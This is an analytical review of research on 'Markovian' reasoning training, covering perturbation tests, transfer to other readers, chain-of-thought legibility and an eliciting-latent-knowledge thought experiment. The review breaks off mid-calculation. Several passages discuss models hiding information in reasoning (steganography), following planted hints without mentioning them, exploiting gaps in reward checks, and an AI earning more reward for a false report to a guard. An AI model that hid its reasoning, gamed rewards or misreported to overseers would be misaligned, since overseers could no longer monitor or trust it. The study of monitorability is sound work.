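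This combination may explain why a temperature of 2.0 worked here, although the group found in 2024 that any temperature other than 1 eventually made the model worse. In those earlier runs, the model learned from typical texts as well as exceptional ones.

Most of the texts that passed the threshold must have come from questions that the untrained model had failed, since only those leave room for a very high reward.

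The 2026 variant described earlier, which compared rewards with a moving average, collapsed and ended at 0.0%. The frozen-reader runs also used a moving average, with a decay factor of 0.9, so each new reward counted for a tenth of the average. They didn't collapse, so a moving average alone isn't enough to cause a collapse. A likely reason for the difference is the threshold, which makes the model imitate only its best texts.

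The next table compares the two sets of GSM8K results. Its last row gives the fraction of the untrained model's errors that training removed.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Frozen copy of the original model | Shares the writer's weights and trains with it |
| Texts that drive the update | Those far above the average of past rewards | All texts, each compared with others for the same question |
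| Accuracy before training | 35.94% | 19.6% |
| Accuracy after training | 69.14%, 62.85%, 58.23% | 57.1% |
| Errors removed | 52%, 42%, 35% | 47% |

All three frozen-reader runs end above the 2026 result, and the best also ends above the 63.3% of the 2026 control, which sees the question. But the two versions don't show whether training the reader raises or lowers accuracy on GSM8K. The starting scores differ by 16 points, and training the reader can't affect a score taken before training starts, so that difference must come from something else, such as the length of the texts, the prompt, the sampling at test time or the way the evaluation extracts the answer. Any of these could also have affected the final scores. Measured by errors removed, the 2026 result falls within the range of the earlier runs.

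### Sums written out, and answers stated word for word

The trained models' arithmetic texts look like ordinary schoolwork. In a sample from the 2026 version, the model adds the numbers one at a time, keeps a running total, and ends by stating the result, 761, so a reader only has to copy it.

The 2025 version includes a similar text from a trained Mistral 7B, the one that reaches 814 instead of 824. The model writes out every addition twice, first to announce it and then to give the result. This takes up space, and the text breaks off at "Hence, the result of", just before it would have restated the total, so the reader has to take the total from the last line of working. A person could follow every step of both texts and find the mistake in the second, which would be impossible if the text contained only a number.

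During training, Viteri and colleagues track the share of texts that contain the correct answer verbatim. For arithmetic, this share peaked at the 90% reported earlier. On GSM8K it also rose with training, along with the log-probability that the frozen reader gave to the answer. The rise in both suggests that much of the improvement comes from the writer reaching the answer and stating it, which leaves little for the reader to do.

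The measure is more trustworthy for sums than for word problems. Each running total is larger than the one before, and the numbers in the question are all below 100, so a three-digit total rarely turns up in the text by accident. GSM8K answers are often small, and a text may contain the answer 5 only because the problem mentions 5 apples or because 15 appears in it. The measure also misses cases where the text leaves the last step to the reader, or writes 1,200 where the reference answer has 1200. For GSM8K, the change during training is therefore more meaningful than the level.

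The arithmetic runs varied so much that the group's plot of the answer's log-probability shows the best of the four runs for each training method at each point in training. If results are normally distributed, the best of four will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean. A curve of these best values can be higher overall than any single run's curve, and is a poor guide to what a new run would achieve.

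Good working and a bare answer would both state the answer verbatim, so the measure can't distinguish them. The arithmetic samples support Viteri and colleagues' claim that hard answers keep the writer from skipping the reasoning, and the group describes the Mistral samples as not cherry-picked. The claim is weaker for multiple-choice questions. An accuracy of 79.9% on ARC-Challenge could come from texts that explain the science or from texts that do little more than name an option.

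### Notes on Wikipedia articles

The gains were much smaller on Wikipedia articles, where the writer has no answer to state. In the 2025 version, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 10.5%, or about two more correct tokens per article. This closed about a quarter of the gap to 16.9%, the accuracy that the group estimated from 10,000 articles for the same model without any context.

The group suspects that the unusual layout causes the remaining shortfall. If so, the writer probably learned, in part, to make that layout less confusing.

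One sample, which Viteri and colleagues picked at random from near the end of training, supports this reading. The passage describes Boones Mill, a town in Virginia, and breaks off at "According to the United States Census Bureau, the town has". The trained writer restates where the town is, copies a sentence about the roads to Roanoke and Rocky Mount, and then copies the unfinished sentence, so its notes end where the passage did. The article continues with "a total area of", a stock phrase in Wikipedia's articles on American towns. A reader that has seen the first half of the sentence can easily predict it.

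The untrained writer describes a small rural community with scenic views and an agricultural economy, though the article mentions no such economy. Its notes stop in the middle of a phrase about agriculture, so the reader has to continue with "a total area of", which makes no sense there.

The trained notes received a reward of 0.3438 nats. If this is an average over the predicted tokens, each token of the continuation became about 1.4 times as probable on average. Better information about the town can't explain much of the gain. The rest of the continuation names a creek, a river and two mountains that aren't in the passage. Of the names that do recur, the trained notes include Roanoke but leave out the Blue Ridge Mountains, which the untrained notes include.

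The writer mostly learned to copy, especially the end of the passage, and to stop in the right place. This is a sensible strategy for this reward, and anyone can read the result, but the result is a shortened copy of the question rather than reasoning about it. Notes can therefore become more informative to the frozen reader without explaining anything to a person.

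## Whether the answer depends on the text: perturbation tests

The trained writer's arithmetic texts contain both the working and the total, so we can't tell from a high share of correct totals whether the reader needs the working. Researchers can test this by damaging part of a text and checking whether the reader's answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer did not depend on the damaged part.

### Four ways to damage a reasoning text

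Lanham and colleagues developed the standard versions of this test. For every multiple-choice question, they sampled 100 reasoning texts from their 175-billion-parameter model and split each text into sentences, four on average. They then intervened in four ways:

- In early answering, they cut the text off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left.
- In adding mistakes, a second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake. The original model then wrote the rest of the text again from that point and answered.
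- In the filler test, they replaced the text with a row of dots.
- In the paraphrasing test, a model that had not seen the question reworded the beginning of the text, and the original model continued from there.

The dots never raised accuracy, and paraphrasing left it about the same on almost all tasks. For early answering and added mistakes, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against where they cut off the reasoning or added the mistake, and used the area above the curve as the score. A score of zero means the answer never changed. On the algebra problems, the score was 0.44 for early answering and 0.52 for added mistakes. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.05 and 0.11.

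Because the model rewrites the rest of the text after a mistake, a wrong number can carry through to the conclusion. In the frog problem, a writer that continued from the altered division, 120 / 10 = 15, should arrive at 105, but the finished text, if left otherwise unchanged, would still end in 108. Lanham and colleagues avoided a similar problem in the paraphrasing test. Their model almost always gave its answer in the last steps, so paraphrasing a complete text would have led it to repeat that answer.

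### The Markovian model and its control

Viteri and colleagues damage the finished text and do not let the model rewrite any of it. In the 2026 version, they compare the Markovian model with the non-Markovian control, whose reader also sees the question. Each model writes a text for the same held-out question, and the researchers damage both texts in the same way. Each model then scores the correct answer after its intact text and again after its damaged one.

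There are five kinds of damage: replacing characters, deleting tokens, replacing digits, cutting tokens from the end and cutting them from the start. Each comes in five severities, from 20% to 100%. A model's drop is

drop = ln π(answer | intact text) − ln π(answer | damaged text)

where the control's probabilities also depend on the question. The group reports the Markovian model's drop minus the control's. The table gives this gap in nats, rounded to two decimals, for the Wikipedia task, with 1,024 held-out examples for every combination of damage and severity.

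| Damage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from the start | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 1.26 |
| Cut from the end | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Tokens deleted | 0.46 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| Characters replaced | 0.46 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Digits replaced | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The average gap grows steadily with the damage, from 0.235 nats at 20% to 0.981 at 100%. Digits hardly matter, probably because notes on encyclopedia articles contain few of them. Deleting every token and cutting the whole text from either end all leave an empty text, so the three figures should match, and all are 1.26.

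Cutting the first 20% of the notes doesn't change the gap, but cutting the last 20% widens it by a quarter of a nat. One of the group's samples suggests why. For an article about apoptosis, a form of cell death, the trained writer begins with a stray remark that understanding cellular processes is crucial, then copies a shortened version of the passage up to the point where the passage breaks off, in the middle of the word "and". The stray remark takes up roughly the first fifth of this 50-token text, while the end shows the reader where the article continues.

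### What hiding the question does by itself

Viteri and colleagues interpret a positive gap as a sign that the Markovian model relies more on its text. It does, but the set-up would produce a positive gap regardless of what either model learned in training. When the text is empty, the Markovian reader has to predict 100 tokens of an article it knows nothing about, while the control still has the 200 tokens that come before them. Two copies of an untrained model would also show a gap if only one could see the passage.

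The group's other Wikipedia figures allow a rough breakdown of the 1.26-nat gap for an empty text. With intact texts, the Markovian model averaged −2.564 nats and the control −2.900. If these figures come from the same models and use the same scale as the table, 0.34 nats of the gap come from the Markovian model's higher starting score. The other 0.92 nats would then be the control's lead when neither model has a text, which is at least partly due to the passage.

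Results from prompting also suggest that hiding information from a model is enough, without training, to make its answers depend more on its reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applies Lanham's tests to several ways of prompting a model. In factored decomposition, one of these methods, the model breaks a question into subquestions and answers each in a separate context. On every task, damaging the reasoning changed the answer most often with this method.

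One more measurement would separate the effect of the bottleneck from what the model learned. Let D(M, hidden) be the drop of the Markovian-trained model when its reader can't see the question, D(M, shown) its drop when the reader can, and D(C, shown) the control's drop. Then

gap = D(M, hidden) − D(C, shown)
= [D(M, hidden) − D(M, shown)] + [D(M, shown) − D(C, shown)]

The first bracket compares the same model with and without the question, so it measures the effect of the bottleneck. The second compares two models that both see the question, so it measures the difference in how much they learned to rely on the text. As an invented example, if the three drops were 1.5, 0.4 and 0.3 nats, the gap would be 1.2 nats, with 1.1 from the bottleneck and 0.1 from learned reliance.

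Measuring D(M, shown) requires no new training. But the Markovian model never saw a question next to its text in training, and the unfamiliar layout might hurt its predictions. Hiding the question from the control as well would check for this, and agreement between the two comparisons would be fairly convincing. Both models should also read the same texts. Otherwise, a control text that omits part of the problem will be hard for a reader to answer from without the question, even if the text is undamaged.

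### The same test on questions with short answers

On the question-answering tasks, the group measures the drop in accuracy instead of the drop in log-likelihood. The next table gives the Markovian model's drop minus the control's, in percentage points. The group doesn't say which perturbation severities these figures cover, so they are presumably averages over all five.

| Task | Characters replaced | Tokens deleted | Digits replaced | Cut from the end | Cut from the start | Average |
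|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.0 | 42.4 | −0.4 | 6.9 | 43.9 | 25.0 |
| SVAMP | 15.4 | 20.4 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 5.9 | 6.9 | −1.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 5.6 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 3.8 | −0.1 | 4.4 |
| Sums | −1.6 | −0.3 | −4.3 | 0.1 | −1.6 | −1.5 |

The gap is large on ARC-Challenge, where a model can often answer without any reasoning, and absent on the sums, where it can't. Both models get about 98% of the sums right with intact texts, and replacing 20% of the characters makes each of them lose roughly half of its correct answers. So the control depends on its text for sums about as much as the Markovian model does, although nothing forces it to. The group suggests the control does slightly worse because the correct numbers in the question contradict the garbled working. But a gap of 1.5 points hardly needs an explanation, since each model's accuracy on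 the sums is uncertain by about two points.

MMLU doesn't fit this pattern, because the gap there is only 4.4 points. Many of its questions ask for facts, and the control is 13 points more accurate than the Markovian model, so the control should be able to answer without its text and the gap should be larger. The Markovian model has less accuracy to lose on MMLU than on ARC-Challenge (55.5% against 79.9%), but this can only partly explain the small gap.

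The table would be easier to interpret if it gave the two losses separately. A gap of 5 points could come from losses of 50 and 45 points, or from losses of 5 and 0. This matters for the digits on GSM8K, where the gap is −1.3 points, because the digits in a word problem usually contain the answer. If someone replaced every digit in the frog text, a reader without the question could reach 108 only by luck, so the Markovian model must lose most of its accuracy at the highest severity. A gap near zero then implies that the control lost about as much, even though its input still included the 120 pounds from the question. The control probably reads its answer from the end of its text, as the Markovian reader does.

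### Which part of the text matters

If a text states its answer, the frozen reader may rely on that statement and on none of the steps before it. Randomly corrupting the text will still lower accuracy, because the corruption sometimes hits the stated answer.

Viteri and colleagues attribute the losses on the sums to every digit in the working being load-bearing. They did not test this, and their own figure suggests otherwise. In their sample text for a sum that comes to 761, the fourteen additions contain 105 digits. If one wrong digit anywhere spoiled the answer, replacing 20% of the digits would leave almost no answers correct, since

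0.8¹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.00000000007

If only the three digits of the stated answer mattered, about half the answers would survive:

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

The group reports that roughly half do. The calculation is crude, because the total also appears at the end of the last addition and the damage affects words as well as numbers. But the result fits a reader that copies the stated total much better than one that depends on every step.

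On ARC-Challenge, the gap is 43.9 points for cuts from the start and 6.9 for cuts from the end. Both kinds of cut remove all the text at 100%, so the difference must come from the partial cuts. If the figures are averages over five severities, the gaps for partial cuts differ by about 46 points on average.

One possible explanation is that the writer names its option at the beginning. An ARC text has only 50 tokens, and the reader needs only a letter. Even a small cut at the start would then remove the answer, and the Markovian reader would have to guess while the control could still use the question. Cutting the end would remove only explanation or padding. This is an inference from the gaps, because the group's published samples cover sums, word problems and articles but not ARC-Challenge.

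The writer might instead begin by restating the question, which the Markovian reader needs and the control doesn't. But the answer would then come towards the end, so cutting the end would remove it. The gap between the two models is small in that test, so the control would have had to lose nearly as much accuracy as the Markovian model on questions that it can often answer unaided, which seems less likely.

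Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, measured how much the position of a single sentence can shift such scores. They varied where they inserted a sentence revealing the answer in a reasoning text and left the steps unchanged. The early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, and the added-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54. A difference between the effects of cutting the start and cutting the end may therefore reflect only where the answer appears, regardless of what the rest of the text contributes.

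Measuring the answer's likelihood after each sentence would show where it becomes predictable. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a training reward. It computes the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after every step, and credits each step only with its improvement over the best earlier value. If the values are −2.0 before any step and then −0.5, −1.2 and −0.4, the three steps get credits of 1.5, 0 and 0.1. The model in that paper sees the question, so using the measure on an ARC text would require hiding the question. A large credit for the first few words would confirm that the writer names its option early.

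### A sharper test on one sum

Editing the text for the sum that comes to 761 could show whether the reader uses the steps. The text has fourteen additions, from 1 + 47 = 48 to 683 + 78 = 761, followed by a sentence stating the total. The sixth addition is 252 + 37 = 289. The table shows what two simple kinds of reader would answer if someone changed 289 to 299 or removed the final answer.

| Version of the text | Reader that copies the stated answer | Reader that works from the last addition |
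|---|---|---|
| Intact | 761 | 761 |
| 289 becomes 299 in the sixth addition, with no other change | 761 | 761 |
| 299 carried through all later additions, but the closing sentence still gives 761 | 761 | 771 |
| Closing sentence and last total removed, so the text ends at 683 + 78 = | Nothing to copy | 761 |
| The same, but with 299 carried through, so the text ends at 693 + 78 = | Nothing to copy | 771 |

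The second version tests whether the reader's answer depends on a single running total. If the likelihood of 761 stays the same, it doesn't. The third makes the working contradict the stated answer and shows which one the reader follows.

The fourth version removes the answer and keeps the steps. If 761 remains likely, the steps are sufficient without it. A drop in its probability would be harder to interpret, since the reader may be unable to add 683 and 78. The weakest of Hanna and Corrado's models got most of the final additions wrong even when given the correct partial sums. The experimenter should therefore also give the reader 683 + 78 on its own. The fifth version is informative mainly for the control, which could recover the correct total from the question.

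Cutting tokens from the end can't replace the fourth version, because removing the last three additions also removes the numbers 66, 92 and 78, which the Markovian reader can't get from anywhere else. A fair test would keep these numbers and remove only the totals.

Even in the fourth version, the reader needs only the last line and could do without the first thirteen additions, because each running total replaces the one before. The writer probably does need those additions to reach 683. To test that, the experimenter has to intervene while the writer is working, as Lanham and colleagues did. For example, the experimenter could change 289 to 299, let the writer continue and see whether it reaches 771. If it still reaches 761, it has either gone back to the question or found the total without relying on the written steps.

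### Step-level tests of other trained models

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, run similar tests on models that learn to reason from a reward for correct answers. To measure causal importance, they give the model the question and the first k tokens of its text and record the probability it assigns to its final answer. They compare this with the probability after the whole text, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are, and average over all values of k. If the probability jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through the text, the score would be about 0.18 nats. A score near zero means that the model gave its answer about the same probability before writing the text as after.

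To measure sufficiency, they delete every occurrence of the final answer from the text. A verifier, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then answers from the remaining text, once with the question and once without it. The text passes if the two answers match. For the sum above, this deletion produces almost exactly the fourth version in the table.

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles and exercises. Causal importance fell during training on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. They also trained models to answer with no reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, these models did as well as the reasoning models or slightly better. On the other tasks, the reasoning models did 18 points better. The scores therefore agree with a separate measure of whether the reasoning was useful.

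Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also added sufficiency to the reward, which makes the training similar to the Markovian scheme without the stated answer. Both scores rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. A writer could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question, so they checked the results with a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. The Markovian scheme could also delete the stated answer before the reader sees the text. But a plain search for the answer would miss one spelled out as "seven hundred and sixty-one", and a writer under training might learn to exploit such gaps.

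Causal importance is riskier as a reward. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with rewards based on causal importance, early answering and added mistakes. The model could get a higher reward by writing worse texts, since an answer that is partly a guess changes easily when the text is cut. Texts averaged 350 tokens with the early-answering reward and 316 with the causal-importance reward, against 1,890 with a reward for correct answers alone. Fewer than a third of these shorter texts explicitly derived the final answer. Rewarding sensitivity to added mistakes made the model correct itself less often, in 12% of texts instead of 18%, since a model that repairs mistakes is less sensitive to them.

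This seems to contradict the finding that a causal-importance reward preserves accuracy, but the two studies used different models and tasks. In the Gemma experiments, the loss appeared mainly on unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy was 34.2% with the causal-importance reward and 41.8% with the ordinary one. On the kinds of puzzle used in training, the difference was only two points. The Markovian reward is less exposed to this problem because it rewards a high likelihood of the answer after the intact text, not a drop in that likelihood when the text is damaged.

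Yu, Chen and colleagues propose shuffling the lines of the reasoning instead, which keeps their content. The score is the fall in the answer's log-probability under a frozen copy of the original model, averaged over two random orders. It varied only between 0.07 and 0.12 when they moved the answer-revealing sentence, and they conclude that it is less sensitive to content. But the scores have different scales, and the shuffling score varied more in relative terms, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 1.5 for the added-mistakes score. We would also expect low values if the model can copy the answer wherever it appears, in which case the score correctly indicates that the order of the steps doesn't matter.

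Using shuffling as an extra reward raised accuracy on five unseen tasks to 46.8%, from 41.8% with the ordinary reward. When a planted hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model. But the trained model also followed hints more often, scoring 0.218 compared with 0.106 before training. If that score is the share of questions on which the hint changed the answer, the model followed a hint without mentioning it on about 14% of questions after training and 8% before. In that case, an overseer reading the reasoning would have missed more hints after training, even though the model's answers depended more on its text.

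## Who else can read the text: transfer, private codes and human readers

The Markovian reward comes from a single reader, and a text that helps this reader may mean little to anyone else. When people call a reasoning text interpretable, Viteri and colleagues ask in the 2025 version of their paper, "interpretable to whom?" Their example is induction heads, small circuits in language models that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it the first time. Interpretability researchers can understand these circuits, but most people can't.

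The squeezed abstract from the 2024 version is a text example of the same point. Claude 3's compressed version is about 500 characters and begins "F&IRinLMcnbeachvdbyimpsngbttlnckonmdl", while its expansion is about 1,200 characters of fluent prose. A patient person can find "can be achieved by imposing bottleneck on model" in that opening, but few would get through the whole string.

Claude recovered nearly all the ordinary words but got the names wrong. "F&IR", which presumably stood for faithful and interpretable reasoning, became "Factored Cognition", and "st", for state, became "scratchpad". Familiarity with abstracts helps a model fill in missing vowels but not arbitrary names. The wrong names read as smoothly as the rest, so a person who saw only the expansion would have no reason to doubt them.

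This code also saves less space than it seems to, because the writer's limit counts tokens. Common English words are often single tokens, while unfamiliar strings break into short pieces. If ordinary prose averages 4.5 characters per token and the fragments average two characters, both versions of the abstract take around 250 tokens. A token limit therefore gives the writer little reason to drop vowels. A code that saved tokens would more likely be a list of rare words with no grammar.

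### What a separate reader changes

When the reader is a copy of the writer, it starts with the same associations, so if the writer would expand "st" to "scratchpad", the reader would too. The writer could therefore use similar shorthand from the first batch of training, and the reward would only have to outweigh the KL penalty to make such texts more common.

A separate reader has less in common with the writer. It receives the text as characters and splits them into tokens in its own way, so a code that depends on the writer's token boundaries fails. But the writer can still learn from its scores what works with that reader, and its texts could then work only for that reader. Viteri and colleagues call an informative text a "recipient-specific compression" of what the writer knows, and a compression made for one recipient need not work for another.

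Rewarding the writer for the average log-likelihood over several different readers would make private codes much less attractive. Suppose that one reader out of three understands a code perfectly and the other two guess, giving a three-digit answer a probability of 0.001. The average is then

(0 − 6.91 − 6.91) / 3 ≈ −4.6 nats

Plain working that leads all three readers to give the answer a probability of 0.9 scores −0.1. Scoring with several readers would not exclude codes that all of them know. Language models learn from largely overlapping collections of web text, so a string like the squeezed abstract might be readable to several of them but not to people. Viteri and colleagues used other models only to test the texts, not to supply the reward.

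### Texts scored by other models

The 2024 paper includes an early version of the test, in which Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, read arithmetic texts written by Mistral 7B. Before training, Llama already predicted the answers better than Mistral did. One model can therefore use the same text better than another without a private code, so comparing raw likelihoods between readers is a poor way to judge legibility. The later tests instead measure each reader's gain over its own score on the baseline text.

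In the first of these, Llama 3.1 8B wrote texts for GSM8K, and three models from other families scored them: Mistral 7B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The results are averages over three training runs. In the second, Mistral wrote notes on Wikipedia articles and Llama scored them, averaged over six runs. (The main text of the 2025 version names Llama as the writer of these notes, but the caption of the plot names Mistral.)

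In both tests, the gain for the other models rose during training along with the gain for the writer's own reader. Viteri and colleagues conclude that the writer learns to write generic texts that don't exploit its own reader's peculiarities.

The joint rise is good evidence that at least part of what the writer learns is useful to other models, but weaker evidence that all of it is, because two quantities can rise together even if one increases far more than the other. The share of the gain that transfers would be more informative. If the writer's own reader gained 2 nats and another model gained 0.5, three quarters of the improvement would be specific to the first reader, or at least beyond the abilities of the second.

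Averaging can also hide a code that develops in only one run. If five of six runs gave the other reader a gain of 1 nat and the sixth gave it nothing, the average would still be 0.83 nats. Separate curves for each run would be a better test, especially since the group's GSM8K runs differed so much in accuracy.

The transfer of the gains on Wikipedia isn't surprising. In the Boones Mill sample, the writer copied an unfinished sentence that would help any model that has read many Wikipedia articles about American towns. The notes help other models for the same reason that the original passage would.

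### What GPT-2 can show

Viteri and colleagues included GPT-2 because it is weak. They reason that such a small model could not detect sophisticated steganography (hiding a message inside text that looks innocent), so any benefit it gets from the texts must come from something simpler.

The argument makes it less likely that elaborate codes are the main source of the gain, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 follows the steps. Even the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion weights and is very poor at word problems, so it would struggle to finish a solution that someone else had started. But it can copy a number, and a model that merely repeats the last number in the frog text after "Answer:" will give 108 a high probability. The weaker the reader, the more likely its gain comes from the stated answer.

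A text that helps GPT-2 could also contain a private code alongside a plainly stated answer. Suppose Llama gains 3 nats from a text and GPT-2 gains 2. The remaining nat could come from a code that only Llama can read, or from ordinary steps that GPT-2 is too weak to use. Comparing the two gains can't distinguish these explanations.

Editing the texts before other models read them would help. One edit is to delete the stated answer, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues do. Another is to reword the text, which keeps the content but destroys signals carried by the choice of words. The table gives the expected gain for another model under three explanations.

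| Text the other model reads | It copies the stated answer | It follows the steps | The text works through a private code |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Gain | Gain | No gain |
| Stated answer deleted | No gain | Gain, if it can do the last step | No gain |
| Reworded by a third model | Gain | Gain | No gain, and the writer's own reader loses its gain |

The choice of test reader matters in the second row. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues want a very strong verifier, so that it can use sophisticated reasoning, and they find that it makes almost no difference which strong verifier they use. They also call their measure permissive, because a text can pass without containing every necessary step. A strong reader may fill the gaps in a poor explanation, while GPT-2 may fail to use a good one. If GPT-2 still gained after the deletion, the steps must be very easy to follow. If even a strong model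 gained nothing, the steps probably contained little.

### Legible steps and missing steps

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide readability into two scores, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person could follow the text unaided, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigns the scores using a prompt that includes example scores for a geometry question.

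| Reasoning text | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and shows all the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Gives only the last step, √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the complete reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

A capable reader could answer 5 from any of the first four texts, so the Markovian reward would barely distinguish between them. Coverage does distinguish between them, and it would be lower still for a text containing only the number 5. Llama would have no trouble with the German text, but a person who doesn't know German would learn little more than the numbers, if even those. Emmons and colleagues deliberately give such texts a legibility of zero, because an overseer should notice an unexpected change of language.

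They first checked the scoring on deliberately damaged texts. Encoding the reasoning or rewriting it in an invented language lowered its legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, depending on the damage. Removing the most important step lowered coverage but often left legibility intact. They then scored five reasoning models on hard tests, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science, counting only the questions each model answered correctly.

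Legibility ranged from 97.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage from 95.3% for Qwen3 to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results were similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, although Qwen3's scores fell to 93.6% and 94.0%. No text scored below 2 for legibility. Most complaints were about repetitive or convoluted writing, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. The coverage failures were more worrying. Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a solution that its reasoning never mentioned.

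These scores suggest that ordinary reasoning models wrote readable text in 2025, when all five models came out. They are limited evidence about private codes, because Emmons and colleagues did not look for models that hide information on purpose, and a fluent text with a signal in its choice of synonyms would receive full marks. The scorer is also a language model, so it might accept a gap in the reasoning that a person could not follow. Still, the measurement requires no training and would be useful for Markovian texts. The Markovian reward doesn't depend on coverage, so comparing scores from before and after training would show whether coverage improves anyway.

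### Reward pressure and readability

Training can unintentionally make reasoning harder to read. On a matrix task, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that accuracy improved while the texts became high-level plans that no longer showed the intermediate results. Across their 40 tasks, the sufficiency of the texts before training correlated with their sufficiency afterward at 0.62, and texts that started out vague rarely became clearer.

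Sufficiency improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before the reinforcement learning also improved sufficiency considerably. For the Markovian scheme, this suggests that the untrained writer's style matters at least as much as the reward, and the KL penalty is based on the same assumption.

Skaf and colleagues (2025) reported that models can learn to write steganographic reasoning when training supervises the reasoning as well as the answer. The Markovian reward also depends on the reasoning text, but it only measures whether the text helps a reader predict the answer. It doesn't penalize any particular content, so it gives the writer no direct reason to hide anything. A penalty for suspicious-looking reasoning would create one. Emmons and colleagues advise against training even on their own legibility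 and coverage scores, because models might learn to satisfy the scorer without staying readable.

### People as readers

None of the group's versions includes a study with people. The 2025 version describes one in which people would read the texts and try to predict the answers, and their success could become part of the reward. Viteri and colleagues cite the logistical and financial burden of large trials, use transfer between models as a stand-in, and leave human trials to future work. The 2026 version also leaves human trials to future work.

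The proposed study with human readers would have the same weakness as the GPT-2 test. Anyone can read 108 at the end of the frog text, so people would need to see the texts with the stated answer removed. It would also be useful to test whether the text helps people judge if an answer is right, since an overseer has to do this. How often people would notice an error like 609 + 95 = 694 among fourteen additions would have to be measured.

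Such a study would need about 350 independent judgements in each of two conditions to detect a difference between 60% and 70% correct. At a minute each, that is roughly 12 hours of reading, which would cost little compared with the $20,000 that the group spent on the 2026 experiments.

The closest available test with people concerns ordinary reasoning models. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether participants could identify which steps in a reasoning text influenced later steps. The researchers determined the correct answers by measuring what changed when the text was different. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Assuming that participants either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it about 5% of the time. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority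 was right only 42% of the time.

So people can understand every sentence of a text and still misjudge how the model uses it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much each reasoning step matters to the answer and testing whether the text alone reveals which steps matter. The text reveals them reasonably well when the model's answer is wrong, but hardly at all when it is right. Emmons and colleagues found near-perfect legibility, but they scored only correct answers, where the important steps are hardest to recognise.

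The Markovian bottleneck solves only part of this problem, because a person still can't tell which sentences the reader used. Someone looking at the arithmetic sample for 761 will naturally assume that all fourteen additions affect the reader's answer, but the perturbation results are consistent with a reader that copies the last number.

### Predicting the camera and telling the truth

Viteri and colleagues aim for more than readable arithmetic. In an appendix to the 2025 version, they ask how to keep training a model to be truthful on questions that people can't judge. Tests built from common human misconceptions work only as long as people can tell which beliefs are misconceptions. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero could keep improving past human level because the rules of the game determined who had won, but there are usually no comparable rules for determining whether a claim about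 the world is true.

They illustrate this with a problem from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows. An AI guards a vault that contains a diamond. A camera points at the diamond, and the AI is good at predicting future camera frames from past ones. People want the AI to say whether the diamond is still there, even when a thief has tampered with the camera too subtly for anyone to notice. They can train it only with labels for cases they can judge themselves. The AI could match those labels equally well by saying what it believes about the diamond or by saying what the labeler would believe.

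The group proposes rewarding the AI for messages that help a person predict future camera frames. The frames arrive on their own, so nobody has to label anything, and the reward can keep improving the messages after the AI has surpassed the person. The 2024 version called this property of the messages truthfulness. The abstract of *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, a later version, calls it informativeness and defines it as the degree to which a sender helps a receiver predict the receiver's future observations. The frog problem is a small instance in which the answer takes the place of the next camera frame.

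The new name is more accurate because a message can improve the person's predictions without being true. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens, so the camera still shows a diamond. If the AI tells the guard that the diamond is safe, the guard will correctly expect the camera to show a diamond. If the AI explains the trick, the guard will expect the same, but perhaps with a little less confidence. If the guard's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, the false message scores 0.04 nats higher than the true one. A KL penalty would probably favour the false message too, because it is the more ordinary thing to say.

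The truth pays better if the trick has visible consequences. Say there is one chance in ten that the photograph slips while the guard is watching. A guard who believes the diamond is safe might give that event a probability of 0.001, while one who knows about the photograph gives it 0.1. The expected advantage of the true message is

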